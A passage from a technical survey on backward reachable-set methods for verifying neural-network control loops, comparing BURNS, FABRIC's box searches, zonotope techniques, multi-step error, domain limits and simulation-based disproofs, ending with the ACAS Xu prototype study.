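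Sidrane and Tumova used equal-sided boxes for the robot in the plane, whose goal was a rectangle two units wide and one unit high. They computed subsets for seven steps with 5, 15 or 25 seeds per step, then used 10,000 random states per step to estimate how much of the true set each subset covered.

| Seeds per step | Step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | All steps together | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
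| 5 | 34% | 15% | 67% | 23% | 32% | 28% | 34% | 59% | 3.1 min |
| 15 | 85% | 89% | 81% | 75% | 84% | 68% | 64% | 88% | 8.5 min |
| 25 | 96% | 93% | 90% | 81% | 85% | 80% | 80% | 94% | 13.2 min |

With five seeds, coverage ranges from 15 to 67 percent, probably because it depends heavily on where so few seeds fall. Going from 15 to 25 seeds adds only six percentage points to the combined coverage. Each ball takes roughly the same time, about five seconds on average, so total time grows in proportion to the number of seeds.

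The number of steps is a harder limit, because the program grows with each step. The seventh step took more than half of the total time. Coverage also tends to fall as the steps go further back, which Sidrane and Tumova attribute to accumulating error in the plant's bounds.

### FABRIC: propose a box, then check it

The FABRIC paper separates the search from the proof. A search rule proposes a box, and forward analysis computes a superset of the states that the loop can occupy t steps after starting in the box. The algorithm accepts the box only if this superset lies inside the goal, which guarantees that every trajectory from the box is in the goal after t steps. A poor search therefore can't produce a false certificate, though it can waste time or produce a small box.

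The bounds in the forward check only have to hold over the proposed box, so they can be much tighter. Suppose the search proposes [0.6, 0.9] in the running example. With bounds computed for the whole cell [−0.25, 1], the successors could lie anywhere from 0.06 to 0.64, and the check would fail. Over [0.6, 0.9] alone, the neuron is always active, so the bounds are exact. The successors then fill [0.1, 0.4], and the check succeeds.

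Akinwande and colleagues give three search rules. All three start from an outer box that contains every state that may reach the goal, because no state outside the box can belong to the under-approximation.

SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre. Each state variable has its own scale factor between 0 and 1, and SHARP searches for the largest factors that pass the forward check. It uses a line search modelled on golden-section search, which usually needs fewer checks than repeated halving. The main weakness is that the centre is fixed. In the running example, the outer box [−1, 1] has its centre at 0. Every shrunken box contains 0, which goes to 1, so none can pass. The outer box [1/6, 1], found earlier for the cell [−0.25, 1], works better. Its centre is 7/12, and the box can extend 1/12 to either side before it reaches 0.5, which gives [1/2, 2/3]. This is a third of the states in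 this cell that reach the goal.

CRISP replaces most of the forward checks with samples. It spreads points evenly over the outer box and calls a point good if the forward analysis from that point alone ends inside the goal. It then finds the largest box inside the convex hull of the good points, which need not share a centre with the outer box. From [1/6, 1], with samples at 0.2, 0.3, …, 1, the good points run from 0.5 to 1, and CRISP proposes exactly [0.5, 1]. From [−1, 1] it fails, because the good points lie at both ends and the hull includes the gap between them.

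CLEAN uses the bad points instead and looks for the largest box inside the outer box that contains none of them, which lets it handle gaps and holes. With samples every 0.2 in [−1, 1], the bad points run from −0.4 to 0.4, so CLEAN can propose the box from just above 0.4 to 1. But that box contains 0.45, whose successor is 0.55, so the forward check rejects the box. More samples move the edge closer to 0.5 but never past it, because the last bad point is always below 0.5. In practice, some slack in the sample test helps because it labels a few points just inside the true set as bad, which moves the edge inward.

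The search in CLEAN is also harder to solve. The box must exclude each bad point along at least one state variable, and encoding the choice of state variable takes binary variables. The number of binary variables grows with both the number of bad points and the number of state variables. CRISP only needs a convex program. In both rules, Akinwande and colleagues maximize the sum of the box's side lengths, rather than its volume directly, to keep the objective linear.

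FITS is a loop around CRISP and CLEAN. If a proposed box fails the forward check, FITS makes it the new outer box, draws new samples inside it and searches again. After ten failures it returns the empty set. The algorithm can also test sample points from a proposed box and shrink the box until none of them is bad, which avoids running a full forward analysis on a box that is sure to fail.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, January 2026) had outlined the same three searches under plainer names: golden section search, iterative convex hull and largest empty box. That paper contains no experiments. Its version of SHARP uses a single scale factor for all state variables, which makes the search simpler but means that one tightly constrained variable can shrink the whole box. It also defines only the must-reach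 set, for both goals and obstacles. The FABRIC paper added the may-reach set for obstacles.

### Results on three nonlinear loops

Akinwande and colleagues compared the three rules with BURNS on the TORA cart, the unicycle and the attitude model from their over-approximation tests. They wrote their own version of BURNS from its published description. Each method worked back five steps from the goal. The table gives the volume of the subset in units of 0.0001, with the computation time in brackets.

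| System and network | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 6.35 (33 s) | 0.19 (7 s) | 3.82 (9 s) | 0.02 (7 s) |
| TORA, medium | 6.35 (33 s) | 0.19 (7 s) | 3.82 (9 s) | 0.02 (7 s) |
| TORA, large | 4.70 (66 s) | 0.77 (11 s) | 3.84 (14 s) | 0.02 (10 s) |
| Unicycle, small | zero volume (606 s) | 58.8 (158 s) | 194 (137 s) | 167 (50 s) |
| Unicycle, medium | zero volume (1,524 s) | 58.9 (126 s) | 343 (117 s) | 147 (36 s) |
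| Unicycle, large | zero volume (1,001 s) | 58.5 (219 s) | 85.9 (191 s) | 161 (73 s) |
| Attitude, small | zero volume (558 s) | 1.31 (5.0 h) | 6.86 (1.5 h) | 4.05 (3.8 h) |
| Attitude, medium | failed | 1.31 (5.1 h) | 6.68 (1.6 h) | 4.47 (4.0 h) |
| Attitude, large | failed | 1.31 (5.0 h) | 6.83 (1.5 h) | 4.05 (3.7 h) |

On the cart, the easiest of the three systems, BURNS finds sets 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as those from CRISP, but takes about four times as long. Its entries for the small and medium cart networks are identical to the last published digit, including the time, so one of them may be a copying error. The comparison uses the best of ten BURNS attempts. BURNS normally returns the union of all its balls, which would be at least as large.

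On the unicycle, BURNS finished but returned only sets of zero volume. This can happen when the plant's bounds are so loose that every seed is itself a possible miss, as with 0.7 above, or when the solver reaches its 600-second limit before proving that the distance to the nearest miss is greater than zero. The number of state variables can't fully explain the result, since the cart and the unicycle both have four.

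On the attitude model, BURNS struggled to find seeds because it samples the whole domain. Even 50 million samples, the most that fit in memory, were too few for it to work reliably. The box that CRISP found for the medium network fills about a billionth of the domain. The true set is larger than that box, but sampling the whole domain at random is still a poor way to find it. CRISP and CLEAN sample only the outer box, which is far smaller than the domain.

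CRISP gave the largest set on five of the six harder problems, and CLEAN gave the largest on the other. CRISP's results for the unicycle vary by a factor of four between the networks, while SHARP's and CLEAN's hardly change. All three networks imitate the same controller, so the true sets are probably similar, and the variation may come from which boxes happened to pass the forward check.

Sets in six dimensions are larger than their volumes suggest. A volume of 0.00067 corresponds to a box with sides of about 0.3, compared with 1 for the goal. The set of starting states in the attitude benchmark has a volume of 0.001, which is larger than any box in the table, so no single box could certify arrival from the whole starting set. Akinwande and colleagues compare the subsets only with one another, so the share of the true set that the subsets cover is unknown. These two papers give coverage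 figures for only one nonlinear loop, the robot with two state variables.

### Zonotopes: subsets from set arithmetic

Control theorists also obtain subsets without using seeds or proposed boxes. They describe the target by a formula and transform the formula one step back at a time. Zonotopes are convenient sets for this. A zonotope is the set of all points obtained by adding to a centre a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. It is always symmetric about its centre. In one dimension it is an interval, and in the plane it can be, for example, a parallelogram or a hexagon.

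Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems*, look for a subset of the controllable set for linear plants with a free control and a disturbance. To go back one step, they shrink the target by the disturbance, widen the result by the control, and then apply the inverse of the plant's matrix.

For the plant x' = x + u + w, with controls between −3 and 1 and |w| ≤ 0.1, the target [0, 0.5] has its centre at 0.25 and one generator of length 0.25. Shrinking the target by 0.1 for the disturbance reduces the generator to 0.15. Widening it by the control range moves the centre to 1.25 and adds a generator of length 2. The result is [−0.9, 3.4], the same controllable set as before, and its intersection with D is [−0.9, 2].

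Widening is easy in any number of dimensions because it only adds generators to the list. Shrinking is harder because a zonotope shrunk by another set is not always a zonotope. Yang and Ozay first enclose the disturbance in a zonotope whose generators are scaled-down copies of the target's own, with the scale factors chosen by a linear program. They then subtract generator by generator. If a copy is 0.4 times as long as the target's generator, 0.6 of that generator remains. Enclosing the disturbance can only enlarge it, and a larger disturbance leaves fewer states that are guaranteed to reach the target, so the result is always a subset of the exact set.

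Each step back adds as many generators as the control set has. To limit the number of generators, Yang and Ozay replace two of them with their sum or their difference. This also gives a subset, because the coefficients of the two generators can no longer vary independently. The algorithm looks for pairs that are short or nearly parallel, because replacing them loses little of the set. The loss is large if the generators are long and perpendicular, as when a square collapses to its diagonal.

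Exact computation with polytopes is usually practical for no more than about four state variables. On two aircraft models with six variables each, an exact tool stalled at the third step back, while the zonotope method continued for dozens of steps. The zonotope method also computed sets for a ten-variable system over 50 steps. In a simulation with random disturbances, the controller derived from these sets drove the system from a state in the 50-step set to the small target.

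The linear program still grows quickly with dimension, because it contains a block of constraints for every corner of the disturbance set, and a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners. Yang and Ozay also tested a program that uses the disturbance's generators instead of its corners, which was much faster on random high-dimensional problems. But its size grows with the square of the number of generators in the target, so it slowed down more than the corner-based program over many steps unless the number of generators was kept small.

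### Nonlinear plants and loops with networks

A zonotope cannot represent every flat-sided convex set, and intersecting it with a limit on the state may produce a set that is not a zonotope. Constrained zonotopes add linear equations that the multipliers must satisfy, which lets them represent any bounded polytope. Yang, Zhang and colleagues use them for nonlinear plants in *Efficient Backward Reachability Using the Minkowski Difference of Constrained Zonotopes* (2022). They prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always compute a compact description of the exactly shrunken set in polynomial time. Their method therefore uses a linear program to compute a subset of it in polynomial time.

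The method replaces the nonlinear plant with a linear one near some point and treats the error as an additional disturbance. The running example's loose bounds have the same form. On [−0.25, 1], the loop follows 0.8 − 0.6x with an error of at most 0.2. Shrinking the goal [0, 0.5] by 0.2 on each side leaves [0.2, 0.3], and the linear formula reaches this smaller goal from [5/6, 1]. This is the same subset found earlier by requiring every successor in the range to lie in the goal.

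The error bound has to hold over the backward set, but computing that set requires the bound. Yang and colleagues offer two methods for handling this. The scaling method starts with a trial error bound, computes the backward set, and checks whether the bound holds over it. If not, the method enlarges the bound and repeats. A larger bound gives a smaller backward set, on which the bound is more likely to hold. The splitting method fixes the bound and divides the target until the error over each piece's backward set stays within it. Splitting gives larger sets over a few steps, and these sets can pass on both sides of an obstacle, but the method works poorly over many steps. Scaling keeps one convex set and can go further back in time.

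In their work on goal-reaching control, Zhang and colleagues extend constrained zonotopes to a plant that contains a ReLU network and also takes a free control. They represent the network exactly, with one constrained zonotope for each pattern of active neurons that occurs in the domain, and linearize only the rest of the plant. To get a valid bound on the linearization error, they first compute an over-approximation of the backward set and then bound the error over a box around it. This box contains the true backward set, so the bound holds throughout that set.

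The drawback is that the number of pieces can multiply at each step, because each piece of the target can produce a new piece for every pattern, and all of these become targets for the next step. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only a well-spread selection of the pieces. The result is still a subset of the true backward reachable set, because dropping pieces only makes it smaller. Their test system is a car with three state variables and a network of ten hidden neurons, whereas the attitude networks in the FABRIC tests have up to 384.

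### Choosing a method

| Method | Set returned | Why it is sound | What the search needs | What limits it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BURNS | Union of balls | No state inside a ball can miss under the bounds | A simulated state that reaches the goal | Seeds are rare in high dimensions; the program grows with each step | The network's |
| SHARP | One box | Forward check | An outer box whose centre reaches the goal | Many forward checks | The network's |
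| CRISP | One box | Forward check | An outer box with good points | Samples must surround the box | The network's |
| CLEAN | One box | Forward check | An outer box with bad points | Binary variables for every bad point | The network's |
| Zonotopes, linear plant | One zonotope | Target shrunk by an enclosed disturbance | No seed | Corners of the disturbance set; growing list of generators | Some admissible control |
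| Constrained zonotopes, nonlinear plant | One set, or a union after splitting | Target shrunk by disturbance and linearization error | No seed | Error over large sets; number of pieces | Some admissible control |
| Constrained zonotopes with a network | Union of sets | Target shrunk by linearization error | No seed, but an outer set | Patterns of active neurons, multiplied at each step | The network's plus some admissible correction |

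For a fixed network and a nonlinear plant, CRISP is the most reasonable first choice on present evidence. BURNS is an alternative when there are few state variables and the backward set is curved or divided, because a union of balls can follow such a set where a single box fits badly. An analyst can also take the union of the subsets that the two methods find. BURNS could also take its seeds from a CRISP box, which would avoid the search through the whole domain that failed on the attitude model.

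CRISP also needs many more samples to find a box of useful size as the dimension grows. The convex hull of the good points contains a box only if it contains all the box's corners, and a box has 4 corners in the plane, 64 in six dimensions and 1,024 in ten. Zonotope methods avoid this problem because they never list the corners, but the ones that handle ten state variables assume a linear plant and a control that an optimizer can choose freely.

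Because of that freedom, the subset does not certify that the network alone reaches the goal. In the running example, the zonotope calculation returns [−0.9, 2], which includes 0, but the network overshoots the goal from 0. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the car's starting state was in the subset computed for ten steps, but the car missed the target with the network alone and reached it only when the optimizer added a correction at each step. Setting the free control to zero rules out corrections, so the same algorithm then returns a subset for the network alone.

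## Several steps, time limits and the edge of the modelled region

Many of the methods described so far work backward one step at a time. The set computed for one step becomes the target for the next, so every step after the first starts from an approximation. The result stays sound as long as the steps all over-approximate or all under-approximate.

The proof needs two facts. If A lies inside B, every state that may reach A may also reach B, and every state that must reach A must also reach B. Also, a state may reach T in t + 1 steps exactly when one of its successors may reach T in t steps, and it must reach T in t + 1 steps exactly when all of its successors must reach T in t steps. Suppose that Oₜ contains mayₜ(T) and that the next superset Oₜ₊₁ contains may(Oₜ). Then

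Oₜ₊₁ ⊇ may(Oₜ) ⊇ may(mayₜ(T)) = mayₜ₊₁(T).

If Iₜ lies inside mustₜ(T) and Iₜ₊₁ lies inside must(Iₜ), then

Iₜ₊₁ ⊆ must(Iₜ) ⊆ must(mustₜ(T)) = mustₜ₊₁(T).

Both chains start from the exact set T, so they hold for any number of steps. Rober and colleagues prove the first by induction for their linear programs, and Sidrane and Tumova prove the second by the same kind of induction.

The equalities assume that the disturbance can take a new value at every step. If it is an unknown constant, such as the mass of a payload, the supersets may be larger than necessary and the subsets smaller, but both remain sound.

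### How errors accumulate

In the running example without a disturbance, the exact set for two steps back from [0, 0.5] is

[−2, −1.5] ∪ [−0.5, 0.5] ∪ [1.5, 2].

The table compares the exact sets with two chains. One replaces each set with the smallest interval that contains it, and the other keeps only the piece that contains 0 or lies to the right of 0.

| Steps back | Exact set | Chained superset | Chained subset |
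|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, −0.5] ∪ [0.5, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| 2 | [−2, −1.5] ∪ [−0.5, 0.5] ∪ [1.5, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 3 | [−1.5, −0.5] ∪ [0.5, 1.5] | [−2, 2] | [0.5, 1.5] |

After two steps, the superset is all of D, which is twice as long as the exact set, and the subset is half as long as the exact set. The superset grows because the interval [−1, 1] fills the gap around 0. The state 1 goes to 0, which lies in that gap, and then back to 1, so it misses the target, but the chain still includes it. The subset shrinks because it drops [−1, −0.5] and every state that travels through that piece. For example, 1.8 goes to −0.8 and then reaches the target at 0.2, but the subset excludes it.

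### Joint computation

The alternative is to put all the steps into one program, with a separate state variable for each step. Akinwande and colleagues call this symbolic analysis and the step-by-step version concrete. For two steps, the program searches for states x, x' and x'' such that x' follows x, x'' follows x', and x'' lies in the target. The intermediate state must now lead to the target, so x' = 0 no longer qualifies.

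Joint computation removes the error from intermediate boxes, but not from the last box. The exact two-step set touches both ends of D, so the smallest interval that contains it is still D. For three steps, the joint program gives [−1.5, 1.5], while the step-by-step superset remains D.

An analyst who only wants to check one starting set S can also avoid the last box by adding the condition that x lies in S. With S = [1.1, 1.4], the joint program for two steps has no solution. This proves that a loop starting in S is not in [0, 0.5] at step 2, which the step-by-step superset cannot prove.

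Rober and colleagues measured the difference on the double integrator. They defined the error as the excess area of each method's final box over the tightest box around the true set, divided by the area of the tightest box. The error was 24.5 for BReach-LP, which goes one step at a time, and 4.68 for HyBReach-LP, which adds the constraints for all later steps. With the same solver improvements, both took about 0.85 seconds. A third version, ReBReach-LP, first runs BReach-LP and then tightens every box with the joint constraints. It reduced the error to 2.97 but took 1.4 seconds.

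Joint programs for nonlinear plants grow with every step, so one compromise is to take several single steps and then a joint step. Rober and colleagues did this for their nonlinear robot, taking a joint step after every third single step. The joint sets were tighter, but the bounds still loosened over time, partly because the true sets became less rectangular.

Akinwande and colleagues suggest another combination, which computes the single steps first and then uses the resulting boxes as domains for the corresponding states in the joint program. Each state needs its own domain. On [0, 1], the exact two-step set is [0, 0.5]. If a second round of refinement confined both x and x' to that interval, only x = 0.5 would remain, although 0.2 also reaches the target via 0.8. The formula in the FABRIC paper uses a single D for both states, so an implementation that refines D has to keep a separate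 domain for each.

### One common step, or a step for each state

A proof of arrival can require every starting state to reach the goal at the same step or let each state arrive at its own.

The starting set [0, 1] shows the difference between reaching the goal within a time limit and being in it at one common step. For x in this interval, the loop alternates between x and 1 − x. States in [0.5, 1] are in the goal [0, 0.5] after one step, and states in [0, 0.5] are in it after two, so every state reaches the goal within two steps. But 0.2 is in the goal only at even steps and 0.8 only at odd steps, so the whole set is never in the goal at the same step.

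Akinwande and colleagues require a common step for backward analysis, in their property (5a), but their condition for forward analysis lets each starting state have its own step. The set [0, 1] meets the forward condition but fails the backward one. The backward condition implies the forward one, so a verifier that uses it won't wrongly certify a loop, but it will reject some loops that do reach the goal.

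Sidrane and Tumova's test against the union of the backward reachable sets accepts [0, 1] for k = 2. It does not accept [0, 1] for k = 1, although the interval meets their definition of goal-reaching. Under that definition, a state that starts in the goal has reached it at step 0, but the union begins at step 1. Adding the goal to the union removes the mismatch.

The two meanings coincide if the loop can never leave the goal once it is inside. If the loop must be in the goal at step t from some state, it must also be there at step t + 1, so each must-reach set contains the one before. An analyst can then test S against the union and still claim arrival at the common step k. In the running example, the loop can never leave [0, 1] once it is inside, but it can leave [0, 0.5].

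If the system cannot stay in the goal, the claim needed depends on the application. A delivery robot can arrive at any time, but if a docking routine takes over at a fixed step, the vehicle must be in position at that step from every starting state.

### When the disturbance decides the arrival time

A backward reachable set contains the states from which a system reaches the target at one specified time, while a backward reachable tube contains those from which it reaches the target at some time up to a limit. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a trajectory that crosses the target and leaves before the time is up. Its starting state belongs to the tube but not to the set. For safety, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) recommends the tube, because a disturbance that drives the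 system into an unsafe state halfway through is as bad as one that does so at the end.

For unsafe sets, the tube is the union of the exact-step may-reach sets. A state belongs to the tube if some disturbance sequence puts the loop in T at some step, and it makes no difference whether the sequence or the step is chosen first. Checking each step separately therefore doesn't make the avoidance certificate more conservative.

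For goals the order matters. A loop with four states shows why. Let the goal be g, and let the possible moves be

a → g or b, b → g, g → h, h → h.

From a, the disturbance determines whether the loop moves to g or to b. It reaches the goal after one step if it moves to g and after two if it moves to b, so it always arrives within two steps.

Yet a is in no exact-step must-reach set. After one step the loop may be in b, after two it may have already passed through g to h, and from the third step on it is always in h. A state is in the union of the exact-step sets only if there is a single step at which the loop is in g under every disturbance, whereas arrival within two steps allows that step to depend on the disturbance.

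Similarly, Wetzlinger and Althoff prove that in continuous time the union of the backward sets for single times is only a subset of the backward set for the whole time interval.

A recursion finds the missing states by treating the goal as a place where the search ends:

W₀ = T,

Wⱼ₊₁ = T ∪ {x : N(x) ⊆ Wⱼ}.

If every state has a successor, Wⱼ contains exactly the states from which every run visits T within j steps. Each of these states is either already in T or has only successors from which every run visits T within j − 1 steps. For the four-state loop, W₀ is {g}, W₁ is {b, g} and W₂ is {a, b, g}. The exact-step recursion lacks the term "T ∪", so it gives {b} for one step and the empty set for two.

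The same loss occurs in the running loop. With |w| ≤ 0.1 and the goal widened to [0, 0.6], the next state from −0.45 lies between 0.45 and 0.65. If that state is at most 0.6, the loop has reached the goal at step 1. If not, the following state lies between 0.25 and 0.5, so the loop reaches the goal at step 2. The recursion therefore puts −0.45 in W₂. No exact-step set contains it, because a run that was in the goal at step 1 can be at 0.65 at step 2.

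Slack in the bounds acts like a disturbance, so a method can leave out such states even when the loop has no disturbance. BURNS stops each ball at the nearest miss for step t. A variant could count a trajectory as a miss only if it stays outside the goal at every step up to k. The resulting ball would lie inside Wₖ and could be larger, but the program would need constraints for the goal at each step.

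Some tasks set an earliest arrival time. *Online Control Synthesis for Uncertain Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) defines tubes for arrival at some time within a window from t₁ to t₂. For a fixed network in discrete time, the analyst can compute W for t₂ − t₁ steps and then apply the plain must-reach operation t₁ times. In the four-state loop, only states a and b visit g at step 1 or 2. State g is excluded because it moves to h and never returns.

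### Removing the time limit

More steps do not always add states. With |w| ≤ 0.1 and the original goal [0, 0.5], the set stops growing after two rounds of the recursion. The state 0.55 is never included, since a disturbance of 0.1 at every step holds the loop at 0.55 forever. Once two successive sets Wⱼ are equal, all later ones are equal too, so increasing k adds no states.

An avoidance proof can sometimes cover all future steps. If the one-step superset of an unsafe set T lies inside T, every state with a successor in T is already in T, so a loop that starts outside T never enters it. Rober and colleagues found this in their quadrotor test, where the first superset fell inside the obstacle. They had planned for six steps but could stop after one, because the proof already covered all later steps. The argument still requires the trajectories to stay in the region where the bounds hold.

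### States outside the domain

The bounds on the network and the plant hold only on the domain D. Rober and colleagues assume that their operating region contains all possible previous states, and Akinwande and colleagues assume that D contains the states in which they expect the system to remain. If either assumption is wrong, an avoidance certificate can be false.

Suppose an analyst models the running example only on [0, 2], with [0, 0.5] as the obstacle. Within this domain, the one-step set is [0.5, 1] and the two-step set is [0, 0.5]. The starting set [1.7, 1.9] overlaps neither these sets nor the obstacle, so the two-step certificate passes. But every trajectory from this starting set hits the obstacle at step 2. For example, 1.8 goes to −0.8, which is outside the domain, and then to 0.2.

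To rule this out, the analyst has to prove that trajectories from S stay in D throughout the time the certificate covers. The analyst can do this by showing that the loop maps D into itself, as it does for [−2, 2], or that an enclosure of the forward trajectories from S lies in D. Alternatively, the analyst can treat everything outside D as unsafe and add to the superset any state that may leave D. A certificate then proves that the loop avoids the obstacle and stays in D.

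If the goal lies in D and the subsets are computed step by step, a proof that the loop reaches the goal also proves that it stays in D until then. Every trajectory from I₂ goes to I₁ and then to the goal, and all three sets lie in D.

Joint searches for a miss are riskier because a trajectory that leaves D does not count as a miss if the program requires every intermediate state to lie in D. For example, with D = [0, 2], the seed 1.8 reaches the goal [0, 0.5] in two steps, passing through −0.8. The nearest miss that stays in D starts at 1, so the search would certify all of [1, 2]. But 1.3 goes to −0.3 and then to 0.7, outside the goal. To prevent this error, the program has to count leaving D as a miss.

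A ball around a seed can also extend past the edge of D. Suppose D is [−0.9, 0.9] and the seed is 0.8, with a single step. The nearest miss in D is 0.5, at a distance of 0.3, so the ball is [0.5, 1.1]. It contains 1.05, which goes to −0.05 and misses the goal. The search covered only D and did not check that state, so the ball has to be cut to [0.5, 0.9].

The ball does not need to be cut to D if the whole backward set lies strictly inside D. Any straight line from the seed to a point outside D then leaves the backward set before it leaves D, so the search finds a miss before the ball can reach the edge of D. Sidrane and Tumova choose D from simulated trajectories and enlarge it if it turns out not to contain the backward sets. Cutting each ball to D and counting departures from D as misses keeps the result sound even if D is too small, in which case the only effect is a smaller subset.

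For avoidance, a domain based on simulations is more dangerous. Suppose the disturbed running example starts at 0.5, with w drawn uniformly from [−0.1, 0.1] at each step. After five steps the state can be anywhere from 0 to 1. But only one run in 1,920 leaves [0.1, 0.9], because the disturbances have to be close to their limits, with alternating signs, at almost every step. A thousand simulations would probably include no such run, so the domain [0.1, 0.9] would look safe.

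Rober and colleagues handle physical limits in nonlinear models by clipping the state, for example at a vehicle's top speed. The model then cannot exceed the limit, but one still has to check whether the real vehicle can.

### Between the steps

A discrete-time certificate applies only at the time steps. An earlier section gave a certificate that the undisturbed loop, starting in [1.2, 1.5], is clear of the obstacle [0, 0.5] at steps 0 and 1. After one step, the state lies between −0.5 and −0.2. If the state is a position that changes continuously, every trajectory passes through the whole obstacle between these steps, even though the certificate is correct.

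A shorter jump can still pass through a corner of the obstacle. In Rober and colleagues' linear robot example, the obstacle is a square reaching one unit from the origin in each direction, and the robot can move about one unit along each axis in a step. A straight move from (−1.1, 0.6) to (−0.6, 1.1) starts and ends outside the square but passes through (−0.85, 0.85), which is inside.

If the plant's speed never exceeds v and a step lasts δ, the plant is always within vδ/2 of its position at either the previous step or the next one. Widening the obstacle by vδ/2 on every side therefore makes the certificate cover the motion between steps. For the robot, this means widening the square by about half a unit.

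Checking for arrival at a goal only at discrete steps may leave a loop uncertified if it crosses the goal between two steps, but it cannot certify an arrival that doesn't happen.

Wetzlinger and Althoff cover the time between steps directly for linear plants. For the part of the motion that does not depend on the inputs, they take the convex hull of the sets at the start and end of each step and add an error term that shrinks roughly with the square of the step length. Their method does not apply to a fixed network.

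The time step can also cause errors at the steps themselves, because the forward Euler rule only approximates the plant's next state. A certificate applies to the physical plant only if the disturbance set is large enough to include this error.

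## Disproving a claim, and using both kinds of set together

When an avoidance or reaching certificate fails, the loop may still be safe or still reach its goal. Disproving safety requires a subset of the may-reach set of the unsafe set, which contains only states from which the loop can become unsafe. Disproving that the loop reaches its goal requires a superset of the goal's must-reach set. This superset contains every state from which the loop is certain to reach the goal, so from any state outside it, some disturbance makes the loop miss.

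The table lists all four sets for starting states S, an unsafe set A and a goal G.

| Set | Test | Claim proved | Open if the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superset of mayₜ(A) | S lies outside it for every t from 0 to k | No trajectory from S is in A at any step up to k | Whether the loop can enter A or the superset is too large |
| Subset of mayₜ(A) | S overlaps it for some t | Some trajectory from S is in A at step t | Whether S is safe or the subset is too small |
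| Subset of mustₜ(G) | It contains all of S | Every trajectory from S is in G at step t | Whether some trajectory misses or the subset is too small |
| Superset of mustₜ(G) | It leaves out part of S | Some trajectory from S is outside G at step t | Whether all trajectories arrive or the superset is too large |

Without a disturbance, one subset and one superset of the preimage are enough for all four tests. In the running example, the subset [5/6, 1] proves arrival if [0, 0.5] is a goal and proves a collision if [0, 0.5] is an obstacle.

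When the system has a disturbance w, an analyst can compute both disproof sets by fixing w at a single value. The preimage for that value contains the must-reach set and lies inside the may-reach set, so any subset of the preimage also lies inside the may-reach set, and any superset of it also contains the must-reach set.

Suppose |w| ≤ 0.1 in the running example. On the cell [−0.25, 1], fixing w at −0.1 gives the bounds 0.5 − 0.6x ≤ x' ≤ 0.9 − 0.6x. This range lies inside [0, 0.5] for x between 2/3 and 5/6, so if [0, 0.5] is an obstacle, the loop can hit it from all these states. The same linear bounds were too loose to prove that any state is certain to arrive. Fixing w at 0.1 instead gives a range that overlaps [0, 0.5] only for x ≥ 1/3, so if [0, 0.5] is a goal, the loop misses it from every state below 1/3 when w = 0.1.

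A state that misses the goal at one step may still reach it at another. Without a disturbance, a state outside the supersets for all steps from 0 to k does not reach the goal at any of them. With a disturbance, this test is not enough, because a state can lie outside every exact-step must-reach set and still reach the goal under every disturbance, as state a did in the four-state loop. To disprove guaranteed arrival within k steps, we must show that the state lies outside a superset of Wₖ, the set from the recursion that treats the goal as the end of the search.

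Programmers use subsets of the may-reach set to find bugs. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2023) presents a proof system for statements of the form "every starting state in P has at least one execution that ends in an error". The older incorrectness logic works forward and proves that each listed error can occur from some listed starting state, without identifying which one. For a program that sets z to 42 when x is even and y is odd, the older logic can link the error z = 42 to the set of starting states with z = 11, even though some of those states, such as those where x and y are both 0, don't produce the error. The newer logic finds the actual cause, which is an even x and an odd y.

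A verifier can also search for a proof and a disproof at the same time. *Safety Model Checking with Complementary Approximations* (2016) describes a method that keeps one sequence of over-approximate sets to prove safety and a second sequence to prove the system unsafe.

### Simulation as a disproof

A single simulated trajectory can often replace either disproof set. If it starts in S and enters A, the loop is unsafe. If it starts in S and stays outside G at every step up to k, the loop is not guaranteed to reach G in time. With a disturbance, the analyst also has to choose a value of w for each step.

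Mitchell calls simulation the typical way to disprove safety, whereas a proof of safety has to cover infinitely many trajectories. Simulation usually takes less computation because it runs the network directly, without bounds or a mixed-integer program, and the amount grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

A simulated trajectory can still be slightly wrong because of rounding and, for continuous plants, numerical integration, so verification tools check it. According to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the tool CORA first simulates random runs and attempts a proof only if none violates the specification. If one does, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis. The tool JuliaReach encloses the trajectory from a single starting state in a sequence of sets. If one of these sets lies entirely inside the unsafe set, the true trajectory enters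 the unsafe set too. An over-approximation can therefore prove a collision when the analysis runs forward from one state.

Finding a starting state that leads to a failure is the harder problem. Random simulation can miss rare failures, and backward analysis can help locate them.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, combined backward analysis with simulation to test an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, ACAS Xu advises no turn or commands a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The prototype replaced a large lookup table with 45 neural networks. Most earlier verification had checked single network outputs, such as whether the system commands a turn when an intruder approaches head-on. These checks could not show whether the aircraft would avoid each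 other over a whole encounter.

Bak and Tran modified the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running a network. All states in a grid cell then receive the same command, so running the network once per cell is enough. Their search works backward from near-collisions, in which the aircraft have no vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. For each possible command, the motion over one second is linear and invertible, so the search can compute exactly where the aircraft were a second earlier. It keeps the cells where the network issues that command and repeats the process from there. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's operating range, it has found a path from a valid starting state to a near-collision.

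The backward set is exact for the rounded system, but for the original system it is neither a superset nor a subset. Bak and Tran therefore simulated the original system from a point in each starting set they found. If that simulation ended safely, they made the grid finer and searched again.

With the coarsest grid, the search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the original system failed from the same starting points. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when ACAS Xu turned it back into danger.

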